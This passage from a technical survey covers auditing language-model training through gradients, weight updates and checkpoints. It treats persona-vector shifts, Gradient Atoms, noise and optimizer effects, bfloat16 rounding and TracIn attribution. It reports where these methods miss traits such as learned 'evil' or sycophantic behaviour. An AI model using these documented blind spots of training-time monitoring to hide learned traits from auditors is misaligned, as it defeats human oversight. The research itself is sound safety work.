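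If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.99, its error would be −0.01 and the gradient would be close to zero. A gradient therefore reflects what the model got wrong about a text, which may be a small part of what the text contains.

### Turning the pieces into words

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to translate gradients into vocabulary tokens. It used the logit lens, an older technique that treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer and computes which tokens it would make likely. Since a gradient matrix is built from input vectors and error-signal vectors, they applied the lens to those vectors instead of to the whole matrix.

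They concentrated on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token separately, as opposed to attention, which moves information between tokens. An MLP has two matrices. One takes in the residual stream and determines how strongly each of several thousand neurons responds, and the other turns those responses into an output. In Katz and colleagues' account, a training step does something different to each:

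- In the input matrix, the update adds copies of the current input to some neurons' weights and subtracts them from others. When a similar input comes again, those neurons respond more or less strongly than before. The paper calls this the imprint.
- In the output matrix, the update subtracts the error signal. Because the error signal contains the target token with a negative sign, the layer's output moves towards the target. The paper calls this the shift.

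In one experiment, they edited the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to answer "Paris" to the prompt "Obama grew up in". Because of the negative sign, the target should be the least likely token under the lens, so they displayed that token. It was "Paris" at most layers. Some other positions gave related words such as "Macron", and some lower layers gave words that were hard to explain.

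Katz and colleagues also checked the mathematics on 100 such edits of GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. Outside the last layer, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time, but most tokens contributed almost nothing. In the largest GPT-2, the important contributions came from the tokens naming the subject, in the early layers, and from the prompt's last token, around the second quarter of the layers. This leaves an auditor only a few vectors to read per text.

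The best evidence for the account is an edit that skips the backward pass. The researchers computed the outer product of the last token's input to one output matrix and the vocabulary vector for the desired answer, then added it to that matrix's weights. This made the largest GPT-2 give the new answer for 99.4% of 1,000 prompts, the same as ROME, an established editing method. On paraphrases of the prompts, it worked 41.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for ROME. The shift is therefore enough to change the answer to one prompt, but it explains less of how a model applies a new fact more widely.

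These edits are much simpler than training. Their loss depended on one token, whereas in pretraining every token has its own target. They also used plain gradient descent without batches. An optimizer such as Adam changes both the rank of the update and the weight of each piece.

Later work has filled two of the gaps. Katz and Wolf extended the analysis to attention. There, the backward calculation produces a table showing which pairs of tokens the update would connect more or less strongly. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" and computed the gradient for the answer "Florence". In the attention head with the strongest signal of the 1,200, the update would increase the influence of "Italy" and reduce that of "France".

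The logit lens is also known to work poorly in early layers, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites evidence that it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM. The paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, multiplies a vector by a fitted matrix before reading it. The shift an update causes in a layer's output is also a vector in activation space, so an auditor could in principle read it with the same lens.

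### Measuring a gradient along a known trait

An auditor who already suspects a trait can skip the vocabulary and check whether the gradient pushes activations along that trait's persona vector. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this as

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

where h is the activation at a token, L the loss and v the persona vector. A positive value means that training on the text would move the activation towards the trait.

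For an "evil" vector and openly malicious training data, the average cosine was 0.0122 in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Two random vectors with 3,584 dimensions, the size of the model's activations, typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. A value of 0.0122 at a single token would therefore mean nothing, and only the average over many answers is informative. Along a random direction, that average was close to zero.

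This component is small, but its sign affects whether the model learns the trait. During one pass through the malicious data, the researchers forced the component to point away from the trait at every layer and token. The model's score for evil answers ended at 0.5 out of 100, compared with 90.0 in ordinary training. When they forced it towards the trait while training on harmless data, the score rose from 0 to 97.7, although the model became much less coherent. Doing the same with a random direction had no such effect.

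An auditor still couldn't rely on this number to show that a dataset is safe. When Grant and colleagues deleted the component, the model became almost as evil as before, with a score of 89.6, so it could evidently learn the trait in other ways. For sycophancy, the cosine was slightly negative before training (−0.0013), yet the data made the model very sycophantic. The evil signal also faded as the model acquired the trait and was slightly negative by the end of training, so gradients computed only at the last checkpoint would have missed it.

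### Reading every step of a small run

The 2023 experiment in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* used a record of weight changes to try to work out what each part of a model had learned, and from which texts. It did not look for a particular trait. The model had three layers and was trained on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with plain gradient descent.

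The researchers recorded the changes separately for each example, because a whole batch's changes had no discernible relationship to its text, even though a batch held only 700 tokens. The rest of the method went as follows:

1. At each step, keep only the largest changes, covering about 0.13% of the model's weights.
2. For each weight, collect all the examples that ever caused one of these large changes.
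3. Look for words that are much more common in those examples than in the training set as a whole.
4. Group the weights by neuron, because weights belonging to the same neuron often turned up together.
5. Set the neuron's weights to zero and see whether the model's predictions of those words change.

The third step took some trial and error. Ranking words by frequency returned "the" and "of", and ranking them by relative frequency returned rare words that appeared three or four times. Combining the two rules worked better. For one weight, this gave "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", which were six to ten times as common as usual in the texts that had moved that weight.

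The clearest success was a neuron in the last layer whose weights changed sharply on texts containing certain words, including "war". The researchers looked at the 232 places where the model predicted "war" with the neuron intact, with it removed, or both. Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 130 of them (56%). Typically the model began to predict "war" where it hadn't before, so the neuron seems to have been suppressing the word. The neuron also had many other effects. For example, removing it changed all seven predictions of "kakapo", a New Zealand parrot, which the method hadn't linked to the neuron.

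The researchers then checked whether activations alone would have led them to the same neuron. They ran the whole training set through the model and ranked the last layer's neurons by their average activation on "war". The neuron was not among the ten highest or the ten lowest, so the training record contained a clue that this simple ranking missed. But the researchers could also have found the neuron easily by removing each of the model's 1,200 MLP neurons in turn.

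Overall, the method picked out 46 neurons, and 23 of them had some connection to the words the method had linked them to. That is 1.92% of the MLP neurons, and all 23 were in the last layer. Some of the connections were weak. Removing a "sports" neuron, for example, changed only 14% of the predictions of "season".

The method failed in earlier layers. Removing one neuron in the first layer changed predictions of 330 different words, only eight of which the method had flagged. Neurons in these layers probably build features that later layers use for many purposes, so the words in the training text are a poor guide to what these neurons do. The researchers couldn't connect training text to the behaviour of attention heads at all. When they zeroed neurons in attention heads, the model typically predicted the same token everywhere, which made the final check useless.

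A more basic limitation is that the method looks for large changes to individual weights. Training could also build a feature through changes to many neurons, each too small to stand out from the noise. To find such a feature, an auditor has to look for patterns across the whole gradient.

### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for such patterns by comparing the gradients of many documents. A model learns arithmetic from many examples that push the weights in a similar direction, so Rosser treats these shared directions as the unit to interpret. Rosser tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples of general instructions and answers. LoRA trained 2.2 million weights.

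Each of the 5,000 documents has its own gradient, a list of 2.2 million numbers that gives the direction in which training on that document alone would move the model.

**Correct for curvature.** Some directions in weight space affect the loss far more than others and would dominate any comparison. Rosser estimates these directions with a method called EKFAC, keeps the 50 strongest for each of 136 small matrices, and divides each gradient's component g along a direction by the square root of that direction's curvature λ:

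$$\hat g = \frac{g}{\sqrt{\lambda + \epsilon}}$$

If a gradient has components 10 and 1 along two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, both become about 1. Each document now has 6,800 numbers instead of 2.2 million.

**Learn a sparse dictionary.** After scaling every gradient to the same length, Rosser fits 500 directions, called atoms, so that a few of them add up to roughly the gradient of any document:

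$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

Most of the coefficients α are zero. A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations in much the same way, but an atom here can involve every layer that the fine-tuning changed.

An atom's coherence score is the average cosine similarity between every pair of original gradients from the 20 documents that use the atom most. A score near 1 means that all 20 gradients point in nearly the same direction.

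Reversing the projection turns the atom back into a direction in the original 2.2 million weight dimensions. An auditor can add this direction to the model or subtract it to see what changes.

Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. They corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting things into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser describes most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. An auditor would need the average score for 20 documents picked at random to judge what a score of 0.1 means.

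The atoms grouped documents by the kind of answer they called for rather than by subject, so arithmetic and code had their own atoms but history and science didn't. This may partly reflect what gradients contain. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), which stores a gradient for every document in a collection, points out that a raw document gradient mainly helps the model reproduce the document's exact wording. Its method requires special training before such gradients help the model answer questions about the documents.

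Rosser tested five atoms by steering. Each test used 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before steering | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

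The rise in bulleted lists is hard to explain unless the atom captures that habit. The falls are weaker evidence, because a damaged model also stops producing lists. At the highest strengths, the yes/no atom made the model incoherent, and the model that no longer asked for missing input replied only "Okay." The table also shows the best result across five strengths in both directions, which makes every effect look somewhat larger.

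Coherence was a poor guide to which atoms matter. Of the five atoms, the bulleted-list one had the largest effect and one of the lowest coherence scores. An auditor who read only the atoms above 0.5 would have missed it, and a rare harmful behaviour could easily be among the 457 that Rosser mostly regards as noise. The atom Rosser labels "refusal" is for asking about missing input, not refusing dangerous requests. The experiment therefore hasn't shown that the method can find a safety problem.

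No one knew the right list of atoms for this model in advance, either. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) had tested a similar idea on a toy network where the answer was known. The network represented five features in two dimensions, and their method found five components that matched the features almost perfectly. Moving the weights along one component mainly affected inputs containing its matching feature. They used the gradient of the difference between a model's outputs on two inputs, rather than the gradient of the training loss, because they wanted to explain a finished model's mechanisms and not its training.

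### Running the method during training

Rosser computed all the gradients at the fine-tuned model's weights. The atoms therefore show how the documents would change the finished model, which may differ from how they changed it when it first trained on them. To study the training itself, an auditor would have to compute gradients at saved checkpoints, using the documents the model trained on next.

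The computation is manageable for a sample. Rosser needed 170 seconds on eight A100 GPUs to compute gradients for 5,000 documents and about 25 minutes on CPUs for the remaining steps, not counting the EKFAC estimate. At that speed, computing gradients for all the text between two of Pythia's later checkpoints, about a million sequences, would take nearly ten hours on the eight GPUs, and longer in practice because Pythia's sequences are long. A sample of 5,000 would take only minutes, but if 100 of the million sequences were harmful, the sample would have about a 61% chance of containing none of them.

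Pretraining also changes all the weights, not just a LoRA adapter. Storing 5,000 full gradients of a model with 4 billion weights would take 80 terabytes, compared with 44 gigabytes for the LoRA gradients in the experiment. An auditor would have to compress each gradient as soon as it was computed. The 6,800 numbers per document that Rosser kept would take only 136 megabytes in total, but they already leave out part of the original gradient.

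The results would then have to be comparable across checkpoints. Curvature changes as a model trains, so the auditor would need to re-estimate the correction at each checkpoint. Dictionaries learned separately at each checkpoint would be as hard to compare as separate sparse autoencoders. The auditor could instead learn a single dictionary from gradients at several checkpoints, as a crosscoder does with activations, and track how many documents use each atom. If an atom became common just before a new behaviour appeared, the documents that use it would give the auditor a short list to read.

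### Training a reader for gradients

A developer that already knows what to look for can train a detector for it. GRADIEND, which Drechsel and Herbold (2025) introduced in *GRADIEND*, learns to summarize a gradient as one number for a chosen feature. For gender, the researchers used sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [blank] could" and computed one gradient for "she" and another for "he". Subtracting them removes whatever the two have in common. An encoder then compresses the gradient g for the correct word into a number h between −1 and 1, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the difference from h alone:

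$$h = \tanh(w \cdot g + b), \qquad \text{difference} \approx h\,w' + b'$$

Across seven language models, the correlation between h and the correct gender averaged 0.98. For pairs of races and religions, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. For words unrelated to gender, which the encoder hadn't seen in training, h was mostly near zero. The decoder outputs a weight change that shifts the model's bias when added to the model.

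Most of these features depend on a small set of words, so the encoder could be recognizing the words themselves. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, used positive and negative sentiment as the feature and kept some sentiment words out of the training data. The encoder still separated the unseen positive and negative words, but less clearly than the ones it was trained on.

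An auditor could apply such an encoder to the documents in a training run and look for stretches where the number rises. The encoder would probably need refitting as the model changed, like any probe. It would also have little to measure in text that the model already predicts well. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) had this problem with German grammatical articles. The model was so confident of the right article that its gradients were close to zero, so the study used the gradients for wrong articles instead.

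A more ambitious approach trains a model to describe an update in words without being told what to look for. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) added a weight update to a copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, asked the copy a general question about what had changed, and trained it to answer correctly. The training data included empty and random updates so that the model would learn to report when there was nothing to describe.

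Each real update came from 64 training steps on a single fact or habit, and the researchers kept only the facts that the model had demonstrably learned. Even so, in 100 attempts at describing each new update, the reader produced at least one correct description for only 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. It did better at recognizing correct descriptions than at producing them. It assigned the correct description about 13% more probability per token with the matching update than with an update for something else. An auditor with a list of suspected changes might learn more by having the reader score each one than by asking it to describe the update.

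## Why small updates are hard to read

Most of what a single update changes is unrelated to the trait an auditor is looking for. Even with a perfect record of every step, the auditor still has to separate lasting changes from random movement and then work out what those changes do.

### How long a window to use

Suppose some bad examples in the data raise a weight by an average of 0.01 per step, in arbitrary units, while the rest of the data moves it up or down at random by about 1 per step. After n steps, the bad examples have raised the weight by about 0.01n. The random movements partly cancel and typically add up to about √n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 0.01√n, which reaches 1 after 10,000 steps and 3 after 90,000, more than half of Pythia's 143,000-step training run.

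A ratio of 3 isn't a strict standard either. Chance alone produces a movement that large in about 0.27% of weights, or 2.7 million in a model with a billion weights.

For a lasting change of s per step, random movement of size σ and a window of W steps, the ratio is

$$\frac{sW}{\sigma\sqrt{W}} = \frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{W}$$

*Drowning in Routine* (2026), which studies the training of AI agents, measures the signal in one gradient by dividing the average gradient for a weight by the gradient's standard deviation, which is equivalent to s/σ. To reach a ratio of k over a window, an auditor needs (kσ/s)² steps, so a change half as strong takes four times as many steps to detect.

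An auditor who needs a window of 90,000 steps to see a change learns only that it happened somewhere in that window, which covers far too much data to read. To stand out in a window of 1,000 steps, the change would have to be about 0.095 per step, nearly ten times as strong.

A longer window also stops helping once it outlasts the change. If the weight rises for D steps and then only moves at random, a longer window still contains a signal of sD, but the noise keeps growing:

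$$\frac{sD}{\sigma\sqrt{W}} \qquad (W > D)$$

The best window is the same length as the change. A change of 0.01 per step that lasts 10,000 steps never exceeds a ratio of 1, whatever window the auditor chooses. Since nobody knows the change's length, D, in advance, it makes sense to try several window lengths, each double the last, and to require a higher ratio to compensate for the extra attempts.

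Noise can grow more slowly than √n, as *Representational drift in a code model* found in the OpenCoder layer it measured. If other weights behave like that layer, long windows late in a run are about three times as sensitive as the formula suggests. But an auditor can't count on this. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) studied models trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The large weight matrices in these models followed the √n random-walk law for the whole run.

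### Measuring the noise in a real gradient

The example's ratio of 0.01 is made up, but an auditor can measure how noisy the gradients of a real run are. The usual measure is the gradient noise scale:

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights. The denominator is the squared length of the average gradient G. When the batch size equals this ratio, signal and noise have the same squared length.

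To estimate the noise scale, the auditor compares gradients from small and large batches, because a gradient's expected squared length is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B for a batch of size B. If the squared length averages 65 for single texts and 2 for batches of 64, then |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 64, and the noise scale is 64 texts. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) used these two batch sizes on saved checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, and needed only one GPU per checkpoint. A developer can get the same measurement during training with almost no extra computation, because each GPU already computes a gradient for its own share of the batch.

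*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise scale in 178 training runs of language models with up to a billion weights. In well-tuned runs, it ended between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. At 1 million, the squared length of the noise in the gradient from a single text of 2,048 tokens is nearly 500 times the signal's. For a batch the size of Pythia's, it is only about half the signal's. The measured noise scale also depends on the training settings, and changing only the learning rate moved it by almost a factor of ten.

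By this measure, a large batch gives a fairly clean gradient. But the signal is what the whole dataset has in common, which is mostly ordinary next-token prediction. If one example in 10,000 teaches the model a bad habit, averaging over the batch dilutes that example's contribution along with the noise. This helps explain why *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* found nothing readable in whole batches. Computing separate gradients for suspicious parts of the data reduces this dilution, but increasing the batch size doesn't.

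### Updates that swing back and forth

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, asked how much each weight's movement actually contributes to learning. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies the movement of weight i at one step by the gradient for that weight:

$$A_{t,i} = \big(\nabla L(\theta_t)\big)_i \times \big(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\big)_i$$

A negative value means the weight's movement lowered the loss, so the weight "helped". The method is slow because it computes the gradient over the whole training set, not just the current batch. It also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

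On small image classifiers, between 50% and 58% of the weights helped at a typical step, and nearly all the others hurt. The same weights didn't help consistently, since most helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the rest. In a 20-layer network, a weight changed direction every 6.7 steps on average. The first and last layers of that network hurt over the whole run, and training went better when the researchers froze the last one. They suggest that these layers lagged slightly behind the others as the weights oscillated. In these networks, an auditor who took one movement of one weight as a sign of learning would have been wrong almost half the time. Nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for large language models.

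Random batches cause only part of the oscillation in training. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) describes optimizers that oscillate even when every step uses the same data. An auditor therefore can't remove this oscillation by averaging over more examples.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains the pattern in language-model pretraining with a picture of a river valley. The loss rises steeply up the sides of the valley and falls gently along the river. In its simplest example, x is the position across the valley and y is the position along the river:

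$$L(x, y) = \frac{\gamma x^2}{2} - y$$

With γ = 100, a learning rate of 0.019 and a start at x = 0.1, y = 0, the gradient is (10, −1), so the first update is (−0.19, 0.019). This moves the model across the river to x = −0.09, and the next update moves it back to x = 0.081. After 100 steps, x is nearly zero and y is 1.9. The first update moved the model ten times as far across the river as along it, but over 100 steps its net movement along the river was 19 times its net movement across.

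Experiments support this picture. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) restricted the updates of small image classifiers to the steepest directions, and the training loss stopped improving. When updates were restricted to the remaining directions, the loss fell as in ordinary training, although high learning rates often made these runs unstable. Yet earlier work, which *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) tries to explain, found that gradients lie mostly in the steep directions late in training. The largest part of a gradient can therefore be the least informative about how training will change the model.

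Discarding the steep directions altogether would be a mistake. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that making batches 16 times larger partway through pretraining a language model worsened its loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the steepest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the damage.

It is safer for an auditor to average the weights over several swings before comparing two points in the run. Cohen and Damian derive equations for the smoothed path of an optimizer, and these accurately predicted the long-term course of training in the networks they tested. The auditor doesn't need the equations to average the weights.

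### What the optimizer adds

Even without oscillation, an AdamW update is a distorted record of what the model learned from the current data. In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) measured how large this distortion can be in two-layer models that grokked arithmetic modulo 97.

Xu took the three strongest directions in a window of 20 AdamW updates and the three strongest in a window of 20 gradients. Xu then nudged the attention weights along each direction and measured how much the model's features responded, compared with a nudge in a random direction. Xu used the gradient of the right answer's score with respect to the model's input as a stand-in for features.

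| | Response along directions from updates | Response along directions from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on one task | 3–9 times random | 100–330 times random |
| Model trained on four tasks at once | At most equal to random | 20–45 times random |

Xu attributes the gap to AdamW's momentum (a running average of past gradients), rescaling of each weight's movement, and weight decay. In the four-task model, the tasks' gradients also partly cancelled each other out, so Xu computed a separate gradient for each task.

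The single-task figures exaggerate the advantage of gradients. Xu's stand-in for features uses the same derivatives as the gradient, so moving along the gradient changes it almost automatically. The newest gradient alone scored 648, and averaging lowered the score to 212 with a window of 20 and 140 with a window of 40. The four-task result is more informative because the updates did no better than random directions, but the shared derivatives still favour the gradients in that test.

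The directions also weren't necessary for learning. When Xu removed them from the attention gradients at every step, the model grokked at about the same step as before (3,300 on average, compared with 3,358). Limiting those gradients to three directions made grokking more than twice as fast, and three random directions worked as well as the ones Xu had identified. A strong response to a direction therefore shows that the features are sensitive to it, but not that training had to follow it.

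An auditor who studies gradients still needs the update, because the update is what changed the model. A gradient can point strongly towards a trait that the optimizer then scales down. It's better to use both: compute a gradient for each dataset at the checkpoint, use the gradients to guess what each dataset taught, and check those guesses against the real update. With the saved optimizer state, the auditor can also subtract the weight decay and work out how much of the momentum came from earlier steps.

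Muon causes a different problem, because it makes all the patterns in an update about equally strong. The patterns that were faint beforehand are evidently not just noise, so an auditor would be wrong to ignore them. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) shows that boosting everything except the few strongest patterns worked nearly as well as full Muon, while boosting only the strongest did much worse. An auditor can still recover the patterns' original strengths from the momentum, if the developer saved it.

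### Changes too small for the saved file

Many developers release weights in bfloat16, a number format that takes two bytes and keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (0.0156 and 0.0313), bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts at one of these values, near 0.02 for example, rounds to a new value only after moving half that distance, about 0.00006. Sixty updates of 0.000001 in the same direction may therefore leave the saved weight unchanged.

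Reinforcement learning often uses updates about this small. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Even between copies eight steps apart, over 98% were identical. The training software preserved the small changes in a master copy of the weights in the four-byte float32 format, where they can add up until the rounded bfloat16 value changes.

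This helps to explain why *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning left most weights effectively unchanged, in some cases altering as few as 5%. The other weights may still have changed, so an auditor can't safely ignore them. The comparison counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved less than a fixed amount, but the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. Near 0.001, for example, the gap is about 0.000008, so a tolerance of 0.00001 would miss a weight that had moved to the next value.

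Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a tolerance that scales with the weight. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference mostly disappeared when they raised the learning rate and, in other work they cite, when weights were stored in float32.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes kept occurring in the same places. They compared five models that different teams had trained from one starting model, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Which weights change therefore depends partly on the starting model, so an auditor who finds that two runs changed many of the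 same weights can't conclude from this that the runs taught the model the same thing.

The simplest remedy is to save the float32 master copy, which takes twice as much storage. An auditor who has only bfloat16 files can partly compensate by averaging over many weights. If the weights' true values lie at random points between bfloat16 values, a shift of 0.000001 in every weight near 0.02 pushes about 1 in 120 of them over a rounding boundary. Each of those appears to move by 0.00012, so the average change across all the weights is still about 0.000001. This doesn't work at the start of a run that begins from a bfloat16 file, because every weight then equals a bfloat16 value exactly and a small shift rounds back to it.

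### Changes spread over many weights

Averaging over weights also helps find a feature spread thinly over a whole layer. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* searches for unusually large changes, which would miss such a feature. Such a search may fail even when the responsible neurons are known. In OpenCoder, the weights of neurons that carried particular behaviours moved about as far as those of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, and the distances differed by at most 1.4%.

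If the auditor knows the direction of the change in each weight, they can detect it in far fewer steps by combining the weights. Suppose 10,000 weights each move by 0.01 per step in a known direction, against random movement of 1. Adding them up with the right signs gives a signal of 100 and a noise of √10,000, which is also 100. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1 after one step and 3 after nine steps, whereas one weight alone would take 90,000 steps to reach 3. The gain is smaller in practice because the noise in different weights is partly shared.

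A contrastive weight direction can supply the signs if the auditor knows which trait to look for. Otherwise, the auditor has to find movements that many gradients share, as Gradient Atoms tries to do.

A simpler way to look for shared movements is to stack all the gradients of a run into one matrix and apply singular value decomposition. *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* did this for a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. On average, only 92.5 of about 2,000 possible patterns were at least a tenth as strong as the strongest. That would be few enough to read, but a commenter pointed out that large early updates could produce the same result without any shared movements. For example, if every update were at right angles to all the others and the nth had size 1/n, only the first ten would pass the threshold.

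Another commenter had tried something similar on Nanda and colleagues' grokking network. Only five patterns passed the same threshold, but four of them were hard to interpret, even though the researchers already understood the finished network well. The fifth seemed to represent the memorised answers.

### The same change in a different checkpoint

The meaning of a weight change depends on how the model represents concepts. Suppose an update makes a matrix respond to inputs along (1, 0) because the model represents some concept in that direction. If the model later represents that concept along (0, 1), the same update will affect whatever is now represented along (1, 0) and no longer affect the original concept.

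*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) suggests how much this matters. The researchers took five checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's training and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. They then added the weight difference from one checkpoint's fine-tuning to another checkpoint and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The last checkpoint scored 65.5% before any fine-tuning. Adding the difference produced by fine-tuning its nearest neighbour, a checkpoint from halfway through midtraining, raised this to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly (75.5%). Adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint, at step 300,000, lowered the last checkpoint's score to 19.6%, even though fine-tuning on the same data had raised the earliest checkpoint's own score from 13.2% to 45.1%.

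Each of these differences is the sum of many updates, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a single update stops having its original effect on later checkpoints. But it suggests that an auditor should test an update on the checkpoint it came from, or one very close to it. An early update that taught the model a useful skill could look harmful if applied to the released model.

### Large changes with little effect

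Finally, an auditor can be certain that the weights changed and still learn nothing from the change. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) compares two checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight coding model trained by reinforcement learning with LoRA. Between steps 120 and 150, 56.3% of the 80.7 million LoRA values changed, but the model went only from solving 433 of 542 programming problems to solving 430. When Wang and Sang tested a checkpoint from a parallel run twice, its score differed by two problems, so a fall of three is hardly a change.

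The percentage doesn't measure how far the values moved. The total change has a length of 0.0787, which means a typical changed value moved by only about 0.00001. Larger movements can also have no visible effect. Rao and colleagues saw a sharp turn in their LoRA weights at step 200 that matched no change in the misalignment scores, even though they had ignored weight differences below a noise threshold.

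A steady score doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same. In an earlier run with a smaller model, Wang and Sang compared individual answers at steps 15 and 30. The model had changed its first answer to 85 of the 542 problems, but its score was the same because it gained three correct solutions and lost three. An auditor should therefore compare answers one by one, then undo the weight change to see which differences disappear.

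| Obstacle | Symptom | Best available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A change stands out only over thousands of steps | Try several window lengths, and compute separate gradients for suspicious data |
| Oscillation | The largest part of an update reverses a few steps later | Average the weights over several swings |
| Optimizer | Updates point away from what the data taught | Compare each update with gradients for each dataset, using the saved optimizer state |
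| Number format | Most weights look unchanged | Save float32 master weights |
| Diffuse change | No single weight or neuron stands out | Add up movements along a suspected direction |
| Dependence on context | A useful change does damage in another checkpoint | Test the change on the checkpoint it came from |
| Change without effect | Many weights move but scores don't | Compare individual answers, then undo the change |

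## Tracing a change back to the training data

An auditor who finds a bad trait in a late checkpoint will want to know which training data caused it. Nobody can read all the data from a long run, so the auditor first has to find roughly when the trait appeared.

### Halving the range

Suppose the starting model lacks the trait and the last of 1,024 checkpoints has it. The auditor tests checkpoint 512. If the trait is there, it appeared in the first half of the run, and otherwise in the second half. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests leave a single interval between neighbouring checkpoints (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A narrow interval also means less training data to show an outside inspector.

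One wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, so any test with a close result is worth repeating.

Halving also assumes that the trait stays once it has appeared. Suppose the model has it from checkpoint 200 to 400 and again from 900 onwards. The auditor tests checkpoint 512, finds nothing, and searches the second half, ending up at checkpoint 900. But the data there may only have revived something the model learned around checkpoint 200. If the trait had disappeared for good after checkpoint 400, the last checkpoint would not show it, and the auditor would have no reason to search.

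Testing every 32nd checkpoint first takes 32 tests and would catch both appearances. Five more tests would then narrow down each one. This could miss a trait that lasts for fewer than 32 checkpoints, so it's worth running a measure that takes little compute, such as the shift along a persona vector, on every checkpoint.

Real habits can appear and disappear, at least between releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and further with GPT-5.4. Usage fell in March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew an optional "Nerdy" personality, then rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality.

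### TracIn

Even one interval can contain billions of tokens, so the auditor next needs a way to score the data. The auditor picks a test example, such as a question and the model's malicious answer, and looks for training examples that made this answer more likely, that is, those that lowered the loss on the test example.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method for this called TracIn. Write z for a training example, z′ for the test example and ℓ for the loss. If a step changes the weights only slightly, the loss on the test example changes by about

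$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') - \ell(\theta_t, z') \approx \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

When plain gradient descent trains on z alone, the change in the weights is −η∇ℓ(θₜ, z). Putting this into the formula gives

$$\text{change in test loss} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4, so a training step on z lowers the test loss by about 0.4. If the second gradient is (2, −1) instead, the dot product is 0 and the step leaves the test loss roughly unchanged.

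TracIn adds up these reductions over all the steps that used z. In a batch of b examples, each example gets credit for its own dot product divided by b. Doing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

$$\text{score}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z')$$

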